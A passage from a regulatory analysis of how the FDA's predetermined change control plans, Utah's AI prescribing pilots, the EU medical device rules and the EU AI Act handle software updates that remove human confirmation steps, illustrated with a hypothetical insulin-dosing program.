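The FDA's general policy for these plans doesn't rule out removing a human confirmation step. A plan can cover changes to a software function that contains an AI model, not only changes to the model itself, and a confirmation screen could well be part of that function. If removing the confirmation would otherwise need a new 510(k), it is also the right kind of change for a plan. But the policy doesn't discuss human confirmation, so this is an inference too. The FDA could refuse such a plan because it thinks the intended use would change, or because it doesn't believe that any test agreed in advance could replace a review of the finished product. It strongly encourages makers of high-risk devices to discuss a plan with its reviewers early, and a maker that wanted to connect an insulin model to a pump with no nurse in between would be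 wise to do so.

The FDA would require a protocol with acceptance criteria. The right criteria for removing a confirmation step are an open question, but the hypothetical insulin program gives some idea of them. In the simple version, where only a nurse checks the doses, she catches 24 of the model's 40 wrong doses per thousand.

The acceptance threshold is 1.6% of doses wrong instead of 4%, because the model alone has to do as well as it did together with the nurse. The test result has to be better than 1.6% to allow for luck. With 1,000 independent test doses, the maker could be 95% confident of meeting the threshold only if 9 or fewer were wrong. In practice it would need more than 1,000, because several doses for the same patient aren't independent. It would also need a separate limit on dangerous errors, since one tenfold overdose is worse than several doses that are slightly too low.

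The test doses should include situations in which nurses used to intervene, such as a patient who has stopped eating. The maker could collect them by running the new version silently on real wards, recording what it would have done while nurses continue to confirm every dose. Specialists would then have to judge the doses independently, preferably using the patients' later blood sugar readings, because the nurses' decisions shouldn't be used as the correct answers. If nurses accept every correct dose and catch 24 of the 40 wrong ones, they agree with the program 97.6% of the time, but that agreement includes the 16 mistakes they missed.

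The plan should cover rolling back the update, including what result on the wards would bring back the nurse's confirmation, who makes that decision and how quickly. Section 515C has a provision on giving notice that a device isn't working as intended, but notice doesn't restore a checkpoint. Nurses also have to be available to do the confirming, so a hospital that has reassigned them can't reverse the change just by reinstalling the earlier software.

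Plans that never mention confirmation may be a bigger problem than plans that openly remove it. Retraining a model is an obvious use for a PCCP. Update 5 to the insulin program, whose new model refers doses to the doctor less often, would pass a protocol that tests only whether the model still gets no more than 4% of doses wrong. In the earlier example, more wrong doses reach patients even though the manufacturer has followed its plan exactly. To prevent this, the protocol would need a second criterion, such as requiring the new model to refer at least as large a share of its mistakes to the doctor as the old one did.

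### Utah's staged withdrawal of physicians' approval

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that plans to remove human approval. Adults with acne fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and software from the start-up Nolla Health can prescribe a skin treatment. Bruce (2026) reported the approval on 5 October in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Utah's earlier prescribing pilots only let AI renew prescriptions that a clinician had already written, whereas this one lets it issue the first prescription.

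The pilot resembles a PCCP in that the company and its regulators agreed on the later steps, and on the evidence for each, before the first patient signed up. But it is a state arrangement, not a PCCP. Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine, and a state office that oversees AI experiments can relax such rules for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, these agreements don't affect the FDA's authority over medical devices.

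ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before it reaches the patient |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The software issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
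| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect |

Stage 1 lasts at least four weeks and stage 2 at least eight. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes stage 2 slightly differently, as covering roughly the next 500 patients.

The biggest change comes after stage 1. During stage 1, nothing reaches a pharmacy until two physicians approve it, which is a strong human checkpoint. Stage 2 removes that checkpoint. A physician still reads every case, but the patient may already have been using the cream for several days. Stage 3 only reduces the monitoring that remains. Most of the evidence for removing the checkpoint therefore has to come from the first 100 patients and from earlier testing. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than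 10,000 cases beforehand and called the pilot "just a chance to do it live".

According to the company, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval to move to the next stage. The state also says it requires at least 95% agreement, but its other criterion is that the software must not have missed any "hard stops", the rules that make it block a patient or pass the case to a person, for instance because the patient is under 18, pregnant or severely affected. The state expects this record "across hundreds of cases", which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients unless the state counts several cases per patient or includes other tests.

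The state can't learn very much from 100 patients. If physicians agree with the software in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 89%. If none of the 100 has a serious adverse event, the true rate of such events could still be as high as about 3%, or about 0.6% after 500 patients without one. Serious reactions to acne creams should be rare anyway, so their absence would be little evidence that the software was choosing well. The hard stops are probably a better test because a single failure, such as a prescription for a pregnant woman, would reveal a fault even if she came to no harm.

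The 95% threshold also has the weakness described above for the nurses, because a mistake that the physicians share with the software counts as agreement. To reduce this problem, Utah has two physicians judge each case independently in stage 1, so both would have to miss the mistake. Its *Regulatory Relief Process*, which sets out what the state expects of companies in the program, also asks them to publish how often reviewers disagree with the software, compared with how often they disagree with each other. If two dermatologists choose different creams for 8% of patients, 5% disagreement with the software may be no cause for concern. Companies should also describe the cases of disagreement in general terms, because the type of disagreement matters too.

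Nolla has to report any critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours. The software must then stop prescribing by itself, and physicians again review every prescription. Most software rollbacks restore only the earlier settings, while this one also restores human review. This is practical because the company already keeps clinicians on call for patients.

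Nolla can't loosen the schedule on its own. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to follow the attached safety protocol, and all parties must sign any amendment. The relief lasts 12 months from the launch. The state says the agreement isn't an endorsement of the product.

Nolla's stages resemble those of an earlier Utah pilot with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs for long-term conditions. Physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The law professor Michelle Mello counts this review among the pilot's meaningful safeguards, in a commentary summarised in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

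Doctronic's pilot in Utah could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Utah has since changed the requirement to 250 for each group of medications, and the state must still approve the step. Under the old rule, if the drugs fell into ten groups, 250 prescriptions would average 25 per group, and some groups might have had only two or three. Physicians would then have stopped approving renewals of drugs they had hardly ever seen the software handle. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) let the office's director amend the safety protocol in writing after consulting the licensing division, without the company's signature. This power made it easy to tighten the criteria, and a later director could also use it to relax them.

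Doctronic must also send the state a monthly report on how many renewals its software approved and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed with it. Reviewing denials is sensible too, because a patient whose blood pressure tablets run out can be harmed.

### Does approval in advance make the loss of oversight a non-event?

Some physicians object to ever removing the requirement for their approval. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. A narrower objection is that if a regulator agrees in advance to let a company remove a checkpoint, the company might later remove it without anyone outside the company making a decision at that time.

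This could easily happen under an FDA plan. The insulin maker would run the agreed tests on the version without the nurse. If it passed, the maker would record the result, update the label and release the new version without needing to ask the FDA. If the maker later made a 510(k) submission for some other reason, it should summarise the planned changes it had made, but the FDA doesn't intend to review again whether they were adequate. By then the wards could have fewer nurses and sicker patients than the original reviewers had in mind.

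A dispute in Utah shows how advance approval can also affect people who object later. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board wrote to urge the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. They worried that the software would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce wrote that the pilot was already operating safely because it was still in its first phase, with a physician approving every renewal.

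That answered whether patients were safe in April, but the board was worried about what would happen once physicians stopped approving each renewal. The officials replied that the software would first have to prove consistently safe, and that the state could modify or cancel the pilot if it didn't. They also invited the board to review the results. But the board only advises the state, and it was objecting to a sequence the state had already agreed to. Since then, a working group of board members has begun discussing proposals with the office before they are approved, and Nolla's proposal went through that process.

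Defenders of advance approval can reasonably reply that, without a plan, a manufacturer might decide that removing a confirmation needed no submission, and then no outsider would ever consider the removal. With a plan, FDA reviewers consider it while they can still refuse to authorise the plan, and before the company knows whether its new version will pass. The public summary should disclose the change years before it happens. The lack of a dramatic event on the day of the change isn't a fault in itself. If the tests were good and the device passed them, a second review might only delay an improvement.

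The reply works well for a plan that names the human confirmation it will remove and tests whether the software can make up for the mistakes people used to catch, but not for a plan that covers only retraining, after which the new model happens to refer cases to a person less often. In that case the reviewers never considered the loss of human confirmation, so their approval of the retraining is poor evidence that they would have accepted that loss.

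Utah's procedure also avoids much of the problem by requiring the state to decide at each step. The stages are fixed in advance, but the state must review the results and agree in writing before physicians' approval ends. The company is then expected to publish the date and the results that justified the step. Under an FDA plan, a manufacturer could similarly promise in its protocol to send the agency its test results, and wait for an answer, before removing a human confirmation. It would lose some of the speed that makes a PCCP attractive, but only for the few updates that take a person out of the decision. It could still retrain its model as often as the plan allowed.

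## The EU medical device rules and their list of significant changes

European regulators have written a fixed list of changes that need review, though only for some devices. The FDA chose not to write one. With a list, part of the maker's decision becomes a question of fact, such as whether an update changes the operating system or supplies something that a user previously had to enter. If it does, the update needs review, even if the maker is convinced that the new version is safer. The maker's own estimate of risk matters only for changes that the list doesn't describe.

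This approach is attractive for human checkpoints because a company that wants to stop asking nurses for confirmation has a commercial reason to believe that the confirmations achieve little. If it has never counted the wrong doses that nurses stop, it may sincerely conclude that they stop few.

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) published the list in *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023), usually known as MDCG 2020-3 Rev.1. The European Commission chairs the group, which consists of representatives of all EU member states. It has also helped write joint guidance on devices covered by the AI Act. The MDCG's guidance isn't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the law.

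### Old certificates and new ones

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since 26 May 2021. It has separate rules for changes to "legacy devices", which makers still sell under the older directives, and to devices certified under the MDR. The list from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) covers only legacy devices.

Under Article 120 of the MDR, makers may keep selling legacy devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type. One condition is that they make no significant change to the design or intended purpose. If they do, they must get the changed device certified under the MDR before selling it. The MDR forbids the maker's notified body, the organisation an EU state has designated to assess conformity, from amending the old certificate to cover a significant change. The body can only confirm in writing that a change isn't significant.

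Here too, the maker first decides whether a change is significant. It must justify and document that decision and show it to the national regulator on request. The notified body then verifies the change, either beforehand or during its regular surveillance. But some legacy devices have no notified body. Under the old directives, makers of class I devices, the lowest risk class, generally declared conformity themselves. The MDR has moved some of these products, including software, into higher classes. A significant change to one of these reclassified devices would lead to its first outside review.

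For devices certified under the MDR, the main rules on changes are in Annex IX. Section 4.10 applies where a notified body has certified the technical documentation of the particular device, as it does for class III, the highest risk class. The maker needs the notified body's approval for any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or prescribed conditions of use. The notified body decides whether the change requires a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate. Either outcome is much less severe than losing the right to sell the changed device under an old certificate.

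If the instructions for the insulin program state that a nurse confirms every dose, that confirmation is arguably one of the conditions prescribed for use. Removing it would then need approval under section 4.10, even if the maker considered the change safe. Removing the nurse could also move the system into a higher class under the MDR. The MDR places a therapeutic device in class III if its built-in diagnostic function largely determines the treatment it gives, and it lists closed-loop systems as an example. If the class did change, the maker would probably need a new assessment instead of a supplement.

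Most medium-risk devices (classes IIa and IIb) fall outside section 4.10. For these, the notified body certifies the maker's quality management system and examines the technical documentation of a sample of devices. Under section 2.4, the maker must tell the notified body about planned substantial changes to the quality system or to the range of devices covered, and the notified body again gives its approval as a supplement. Whether the maker must report a particular software update depends largely on its contract with the notified body, and outsiders can't normally read that contract.

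OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2020-3*, a consultancy's guide for manufacturers, says the list no longer concerns companies whose devices all have MDR certificates. The Swiss certification body SQS notes in its own *MDCG 2020-3* that the list's flowcharts derive from a 2014 guide on how manufacturers should report design changes to notified bodies. A notified body could therefore sensibly ask the flowcharts' questions about an MDR-certified device, but MDCG doesn't require it to.

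### Five questions about software

MDCG provides a main flowchart and five further charts, covering intended purpose (A), design (B), software (C), materials (D) and sterilisation (E). If any of them leads to "significant", the whole change is significant. Changes that are part of a corrective action are an exception if the national regulator has assessed and accepted the action.

Chart C has five questions, and a single "yes" is enough.

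**C1** covers a new or major change of the operating system or any component. Moving from Linux to Windows counts, and so does a new version of Windows if the maker has to modify the device's own software to run on it. Routine updates to a standard operating system don't count.

**C2: a new or modified architecture or database structure, or a change of algorithm.** The chart alone covers every change of algorithm, but MDCG's accompanying text limits this to changes that affect the device's operating principles or control and could alter the diagnosis or treatment. Update 5 to the insulin program would probably qualify because the new model may propose different doses. The maker could reach that conclusion without noticing that the doctor now sees fewer cases.

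C3 is the question "Required user input replaced by closed loop algorithm?" MDCG repeats these words in its list of significant changes without defining them or giving an example.

**C4** covers a new user interface, medical feature, channel of interoperability or presentation of data. A wireless link to a glucose monitor is a new channel of interoperability. A new medical feature counts if it may change the diagnosis or the therapy.

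**Question C5** is whether the change negatively affects the device's benefit/risk ratio. The maker's estimate of risk is used only at this question, which a change reaches after four answers of "no". Unlike the FDA's test, the question covers only changes for the worse. It also applies to the ratio for the whole device, so a maker could argue that a more accurate model makes up for fewer confirmations in the same release.

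Chart B can also apply to software if a major change alters the device's built-in control mechanism or operating principle. MDCG's examples of significant design changes include a move from a manual to a software-driven device, which seems to fit update 1, the deletion of the nurse's confirmation, well. Another example is any change to an insulin pump's "advisor", which suggests the size of a dose.

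MDCG also lists silencing, removing or adding an alarm system, and changing how the device handles an alarm. Unlike the FDA in its dialysis example, it makes no exception for low-risk alarms.

### What counts as closing the loop

In a closed loop, a device measures the result of its own action and uses the measurement to choose its next action. A thermostat works this way, as does an insulin system in which a sensor reads the patient's blood sugar, a program calculates a dose, a pump delivers it and the sensor reads again. If a person has to enter a value or approve a dose, the loop is open.

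Under Question C3, replacing that person is a significant change in itself, even if the maker expects no harm or shows that the new version performs better. C3 may be the clearest rule now in force in the EU or the US that names the removal of a human step. It should cover update 1 if the program receives its blood-sugar readings automatically, because the pump used to wait for a nurse and now acts on the algorithm's output alone.

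But a maker could dispute most of this wording. It might argue, for example, that "user input" means information such as a blood-sugar reading or the size of a meal, and that pressing "confirm" provides none. MDCG's wording doesn't rule this out, though the argument is weak, because pressing the button gives the program information it needs to proceed, namely that the nurse agrees.

The term "closed loop" is harder to apply. If the nurse must type in a reading every hour but the program then doses the patient without asking her to confirm, a person is still part of the loop, yet nobody has a chance to stop a dose. Many checkpoints aren't part of a control loop at all. If software starts sending out X-ray reports without a radiologist's signature, a checkpoint has been removed, but there is no closed loop because the software doesn't measure the effect of one report to write the next. The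 maker would have to consider whether unsigned reporting is a new medical feature under C4 or worsens the benefit/risk ratio under C5.

The words "required" and "replaced" leave room for partial removals:

- **Optional confirmation.** Since hospitals could already turn on auto-confirm before update 4, the maker could argue that the nurse's input was never strictly required.
- **Thresholds.** In update 2, the nurse confirms only dose changes above 20%. For smaller changes the algorithm has replaced her, and a strict notified body might well answer "yes". The maker would reply that the program still requires her input.
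- **Timeouts.** In update 3, the program still asks the nurse about every dose, and the algorithm replaces her only when she doesn't answer in time.
- **Batches.** If the nurse approves 20 doses with one press, the program still requires her input and the loop stays open, even if she looks at each dose for only a second.

C3 therefore works best when an update removes the human step completely, which is also the kind of removal that is hardest to overlook.

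### Interfaces and other changes MDCG accepts

MDCG also lists software changes that are normally not significant:

- bug fixes that return a device to its original specification
- security updates
- reductions in delay
- non-medical additions such as printing or a barcode reader

These examples apply only if the change doesn't worsen the benefit/risk ratio. The Romanian regulator ANM lists this condition, which now appears in bold in each subsection, among the changes MDCG made in its 2023 revision. ANM also lists clearer wording for the examples on interface layout.

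MDCG treats new languages, layouts and graphics in a user interface as non-significant if they neither harm usability nor add functions. The same goes for letting staff choose between units of measurement that a blood-oxygen monitor already offered. But replacing a keyboard with a touchscreen or a wireless remote control is significant, and so is showing medical data in a new format or unit.

The broadest entry on interfaces covers software changes that affect how users read or interpret data, if the patient's treatment might differ as a result. It could apply to an update that keeps the nurse's confirm button but no longer shows her the model's uncertainty. C3 wouldn't apply, because the program still needs her input, but she would have less information when deciding whether to confirm.

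Some of the accepted changes are easy to stretch. MDCG allows improvements to "operating efficiencies", such as letting users queue several criteria. A maker might describe batch approval that way, though it would have to claim that batches don't alter performance, safety or the interpretation of data. MDCG also allows makers to disable a feature that doesn't interact with other features. The confirm button clearly interacts with the pump. But a reminder beside the proposed dose reading "Has the patient eaten?" may not interact with any other feature, so the maker could probably switch it off, even though it may be why nurses catch some of the wrong doses.

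### Do lists go out of date?

MDCG's entries on interfaces show how hard it is to predict which changes will matter. A maker that replaces a keyboard with a touchscreen can't sell the new version under its old certificate, but the list doesn't mention a 60-second timer on a nurse's confirmation. The term "closed loop" comes from control engineering and fits a pump far better than software that writes, signs and sends a document.

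Makers can also design products to avoid the changes on a list. To avoid C3, a company could keep a token human step, such as a button a nurse presses each morning to allow a day of automatic dosing. It could also include an auto-confirm setting in the version it first submits, keep it switched off, and turn it on later.

A list can also count too many changes as significant. OpenRegulatory criticised an entry in the first version of MDCG's guidance that made a change significant if it created a new risk requiring a risk control. The consultancy thought the test should be whether the device's total risk had increased. The 2023 charts no longer contain that entry, but adding an alarm still counts as significant, even if the alarm makes patients safer. Because a significant change requires full certification under the MDR, some makers will presumably put off such improvements. The exceptions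 for bug fixes and accepted corrective actions only partly solve the problem.

Defenders of lists reply that lists are predictable. Before writing any code, a maker can find out that closing a loop counts as a significant change. A notified body can check the answer by comparing how staff use the two versions, without redoing the maker's risk analysis, and two notified bodies are more likely to agree. This matters most where the maker benefits from a low estimate of the risk. MDCG can also update its guidance without waiting for new legislation, although its 2023 revision kept the closed-loop question and added nothing about timeouts or defaults.

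The objection that lists invite evasion is weaker against MDCG's list than against a list used alone, because C5 backs it up. A timeout that C3 doesn't cover still counts as significant under C5 if it worsens the benefit/risk ratio. In the insulin example, the timeout let more wrong doses reach patients, so an honest maker would have to answer "yes" to C5. But for partial removals that C3 doesn't cover, the answer again depends on the maker's own estimate, which the list was supposed to make less important.

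### The proposed revision of the MDR

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed a broad simplification of the device rules. The proposal would leave sections 2.4 and 4.10 of Annex IX as they are, but change what notified bodies must put in their own procedures and contracts. The Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would require those procedures and contracts to distinguish three groups of changes: those a maker needn't report, those it must report but can make without prior approval, and those that need prior approval.

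The Commission doesn't specify which changes belong in which group. Each notified body would have to decide this for itself, so one might require approval for a timeout on the nurse's confirmation while another asked only for a report. A common public list could prevent such differences, but the amended section doesn't contain one.

Where appropriate, the notified body and the maker would also agree on a predetermined change control plan, as the FDA already allows. The maker could then make the planned changes without informing the notified body first. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* describes this as deliberate preparation for AI devices that keep changing after approval. The amended section doesn't provide for a public summary of the plan like the one the FDA recommends.

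In *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), the law firm Baker McKenzie expects a delay before manufacturers benefit, while notified bodies rewrite their procedures and certification agreements. The firm suggests that manufacturers might ask for the relaxed standards themselves.

Outsiders would also have fewer scheduled chances to discover an unreported change. Certificates now last at most five years, but the UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum* explains that they would generally no longer expire. Instead, makers would submit a summary of their changes for periodic reviews by notified bodies. Notified bodies could also audit a maker with a good record every two years instead of every year. If a maker's summary mentioned the loss of the nurse's confirmation, the notified body would learn of it, though possibly long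 after the update had reached patients.

However, the Commission's proposal would also make the risk class of medical software depend partly on whether its output only informs clinical management or drives it. In a critical situation, software that informs management would be in class IIa, and software that drives it would be in class IIb. An update that turned advice into automatic action could therefore raise the device's class, even if the maker considered it a workflow change.

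The proposal isn't law yet. The Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* reported on 25 November 2026 that the full Parliament would vote in December. The member states adopted their common position on 8 December but still have to agree on a single text with the Parliament.

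Governments broadly support the reform, but the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) recorded in June that several were cautious about the cumulative effect of the simplifications. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' position would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks and lowering safety requirements for AI. Its members earn money from testing, so they have an interest in keeping it. The association accepts less testing and lower costs only for makers that can demonstrate high quality and safety.

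## The EU AI Act's test of whether human oversight is affected

The EU AI Act makes it harder than the FDA's test or the European device rules do for a maker to argue that another safeguard can replace a nurse's confirmation. Those rules treat the confirmation as one of several ways to control a risk, but Article 14 of the Act requires every high-risk AI system to allow effective human oversight, whatever other safeguards it has. The provider, the party that develops the system and markets it under its own name, must show that the system meets this requirement before selling it. An update that changes the oversight therefore changes something the original assessment had to cover, even if nobody can yet show that the update will cause harm.

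The provider's technical file must include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs, and the instructions for use must describe them. If the provider does this properly, the baseline records what the nurse was there to do.

A system can be high-risk under either Annex I or Annex III of the Act. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws and need an outside assessment, including most medical software. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, exam grading and law enforcement. The hypothetical insulin program would be high-risk under Annex I, and a program that helps a bank decide on loans under Annex III. The high-risk rules don't apply to either program yet.

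### The definition of a substantial modification

Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The definition is in Article 3(23), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* reproduces in full. A change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

1. It comes after the system has gone on the market or into service.
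2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
3. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the system was assessed.

The timing condition can be hard to apply because providers often test an updated version on randomly selected users of a live service, a practice Schnurr describes. If the service is high-risk, the provider could call this development work on the new version, while a regulator could call it deployment of a modified system. Suppose the insulin maker switched off the nurse's confirmation on two wards as a test. The Act's exemption for research and testing doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so the maker might already have made a substantial modification.

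The AI Act allows such trials with a testing plan, registration, supervision by the authorities and the informed consent of the people involved. This originally applied only to Annex III systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extended it to medical devices and some other products.

The Act defines a system's intended purpose broadly, as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as described in the instructions, the technical file and the sales material. If the insulin maker promised in its brochure that a nurse confirms every dose, that confirmation is arguably a condition of use, and removing it would modify the intended purpose. A maker that had promised only "safe dosing for hospital patients" could more easily argue that the purpose had not changed. Schnurr thinks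 that a move from one use listed in Annex III to another is presumably substantial, but finds it much less clear whether widening the purpose within a single listed use is.

Removing a person can also make a system high-risk for the first time. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare a decision that a person makes. Software that flags unusual grades for a teacher to recheck might qualify. If an update let it correct the grades itself, the exemption would no longer apply, and the provider would need a first conformity assessment rather than a repeat one. But the provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasons, and the authorities can ask for them and overrule its decision.

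### When is compliance "affected"?

Most disputes about human checkpoints would probably be about the meaning of "affected". Suppose the insulin maker deletes the nurse's confirmation (update 1) but keeps a screen that shows every dose and a stop button on the pump. The maker could argue that the system complied with Article 14 both before and after the update, so the update has not affected compliance.

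The argument has some basis, because Article 14 doesn't generally require a human checkpoint. Staff may be able to monitor, override and stop the system, as the article requires, even if doses go through without their approval. The main exception is the rule that two people must confirm a remote biometric identification. An update that removed those confirmations would clearly affect compliance.

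On a narrow reading, an update affects compliance only if the system no longer complies. A broad reading also covers updates that change the facts behind the original finding of compliance, so that someone has to make the finding again.

The broad reading fits the Act better. A provider may not sell a system that fails the requirements, so a test that applied only to such systems would leave almost nothing to assess. Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives the example of a change of operating system, which rarely makes a system unlawful. Article 14 also requires oversight that suits the system's risks and level of autonomy. Deleting the nurse's confirmation increases both the risks and the autonomy. A stop button may no longer be sufficient once the confirmation is gone, and the original assessment can't show whether it is,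 because nobody had to consider the button alone.

Taken literally, though, the broad reading covers far too much. It would include adding a second nurse or making the confirm button easier to find, because these also change the facts behind the finding. The FDA's test can cover improvements too, but only significant ones. Schnurr warns that an expansive reading would discourage providers from improving their systems. He proposes asking whether new functions bring new or greater risks, and whether a change *significantly* affects performance or qualities such as bias, robustness and interpretability.

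He also draws on the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding handbook on EU product rules. By his summary, a change is substantial if the first risk assessment didn't allow for it, it adds a hazard or makes the product riskier, and the product then needs extra safeguards. Software updates can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. When a new assessment is necessary, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests on parts of the product that the change didn't affect, so the broad reading is somewhat less burdensome than it looks.

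A threshold of significance seems unavoidable. Update 1 would surely meet it, since in the earlier example it raised the number of wrong doses reaching patients from 16 to 40 per thousand. But a threshold makes the test depend again on the provider's own estimate of how much the human check was worth. Article 14 was attractive because a change in oversight would matter in itself, without that estimate.

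Providers have little official help in judging what counts as adequate oversight. A company that follows the EU's "harmonised standards", a set of technical standards, is presumed to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had come out by then, on quality management. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and were still developing the rest.

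Even when everyone agrees that a modification is substantial, it might not get a new review by an outsider. For most Annex III systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The European Parliament and Council indirectly confirm this by including only biometric systems from Annex III in their list of systems that outside bodies may assess. If the maker of the loan program removed the step where loan officers confirm refusals, its own staff would do the new assessment. They would have to put the compliance case together again and sign for it, rather than just add a note to a file, but no outsider would need to agree before the update went live. Medical devices are different because a notified body takes part in the assessment.

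### Changes the provider foresaw

A provider can avoid all these questions by planning for the change. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after it goes on the market, and to its performance, aren't substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical file. Schnurr adds that such changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

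The exemption fits a model that keeps adjusting itself to new patients, but not update 1, in which a developer deletes a confirmation screen and the system learns nothing. However, the definition in Article 3(23) excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned, and it isn't limited to systems that learn. The maker of an insulin program with a fixed model could therefore argue that it doesn't need the exemption, because it stated in its first assessment that it would later remove the confirmation.

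It is unclear how much a provider would have to write for a change to count as foreseen. "Foreseen" is weaker than "planned", and a provider could claim to have foreseen nearly anything with a sentence such as "future versions may require fewer confirmations". A sensible regulator would reject this, since nobody could have assessed a version without the nurse from that sentence alone. The definition refers to what was foreseen in the conformity assessment, which suggests that the assessment must have examined the change, not just mentioned it. For learning systems, the technical file must also explain how the provider will keep the system compliant as it changes.

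The FDA has to authorise a predetermined change control plan, but under the AI Act the provider of a loan program writes the plan and then approves it in its own assessment.

A broad initial assessment could also cover update 4. If the insulin maker had the auto-confirm setting assessed both on and off, changing its default to "on" would be a foreseen change. Treating it that way could be reasonable if the assessors had examined what happens when every hospital uses the setting. If they had assumed that only a few specialist wards would turn it on, the new default would go well beyond what they had considered.

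### Oversight built in and oversight left to the deployer

Article 14 lets the provider arrange oversight in two ways, which can be combined. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as preventing a pump from starting until a nurse confirms. It can also identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out. For example, the instructions might tell the hospital to have a nurse review each dose on the screen, even though the pump can start before she does.

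Removing a built-in confirmation is a change to the AI system, so Article 3(23) can apply. If the hospital was responsible for the confirmation and stops assigning nurses to it, the software is unchanged and it is hard to find any "change to an AI system". The hospital may well be breaking the law, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but a breach by the hospital doesn't lead to a new assessment. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, so a hospital could assign forty screens to one nurse.

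The provider could also delete the sentence about the nurse from the instructions. The instructions help define the system's intended purpose, so this edit could modify that purpose, even if the provider argues that it changed only a document. This is one of the few places where the Act's wording covers a removal that involves no code change.

Under Article 25, a deployer or other third party that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. Suppose a hospital's IT department wrote a script that pressed "confirm" as soon as a dose appeared. If this counted as a substantial modification, the hospital would become the provider of an automatic insulin system. Hospitals that know the rule therefore have a strong reason to avoid such changes. A hospital that only switched on a setting covered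 by the original assessment would probably remain a deployer.

The original maker is then no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must cooperate with the new provider. Under the 2026 amendments, this includes providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A maker that fails to cooperate can now be fined. The duty doesn't apply if the maker has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The insulin maker can't use this exception because its system is already high-risk.

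The script would still be easy to miss. Schnurr notes that the Act doesn't appear to require a third party to tell the original provider that it has modified the system. It is also unclear how closely providers must watch what their customers do.

### The deployer's impact assessment

Some deployers have a further duty, whether or not a change counts as a substantial modification. Before they first use an Annex III system, Article 27 requires them to assess how their use of it could affect people's fundamental rights. This applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Among other things, they must describe how they will carry out the human oversight measures in the system's instructions. If a deployer later considers that any part of the description has changed or is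 out of date, it must update the description.

Suppose a bank states in its assessment that a loan officer confirms every refusal. The maker of the loan program then releases a version that sends the officer only refusals of loans above €50,000. The bank's description is now wrong, and the bank has to correct it, even if the maker foresaw the change or decided that it wasn't substantial. Because the bank doesn't make the software, it may have less reason than the maker to play the change down, though it still has some reason to do so if it saves money on loan officers.

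The European Commission is preparing a questionnaire for these assessments, with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, the draft follows the structure of Article 27(1), which includes the item on human oversight. The Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 and is looking for deployers to try the draft on their own systems. The duty to carry out the assessments starts on 2 December 2027.

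Deployers will have to send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale. The authority doesn't have to approve the results, and the Act doesn't clearly require deployers to send in an updated version. The duty to update depends on what the deployer "considers" to have changed, so it wouldn't arise for a bank that didn't notice the new €50,000 threshold. Because Article 27 covers only Annex III systems, a hospital wouldn't have to write such an assessment for the insulin program.

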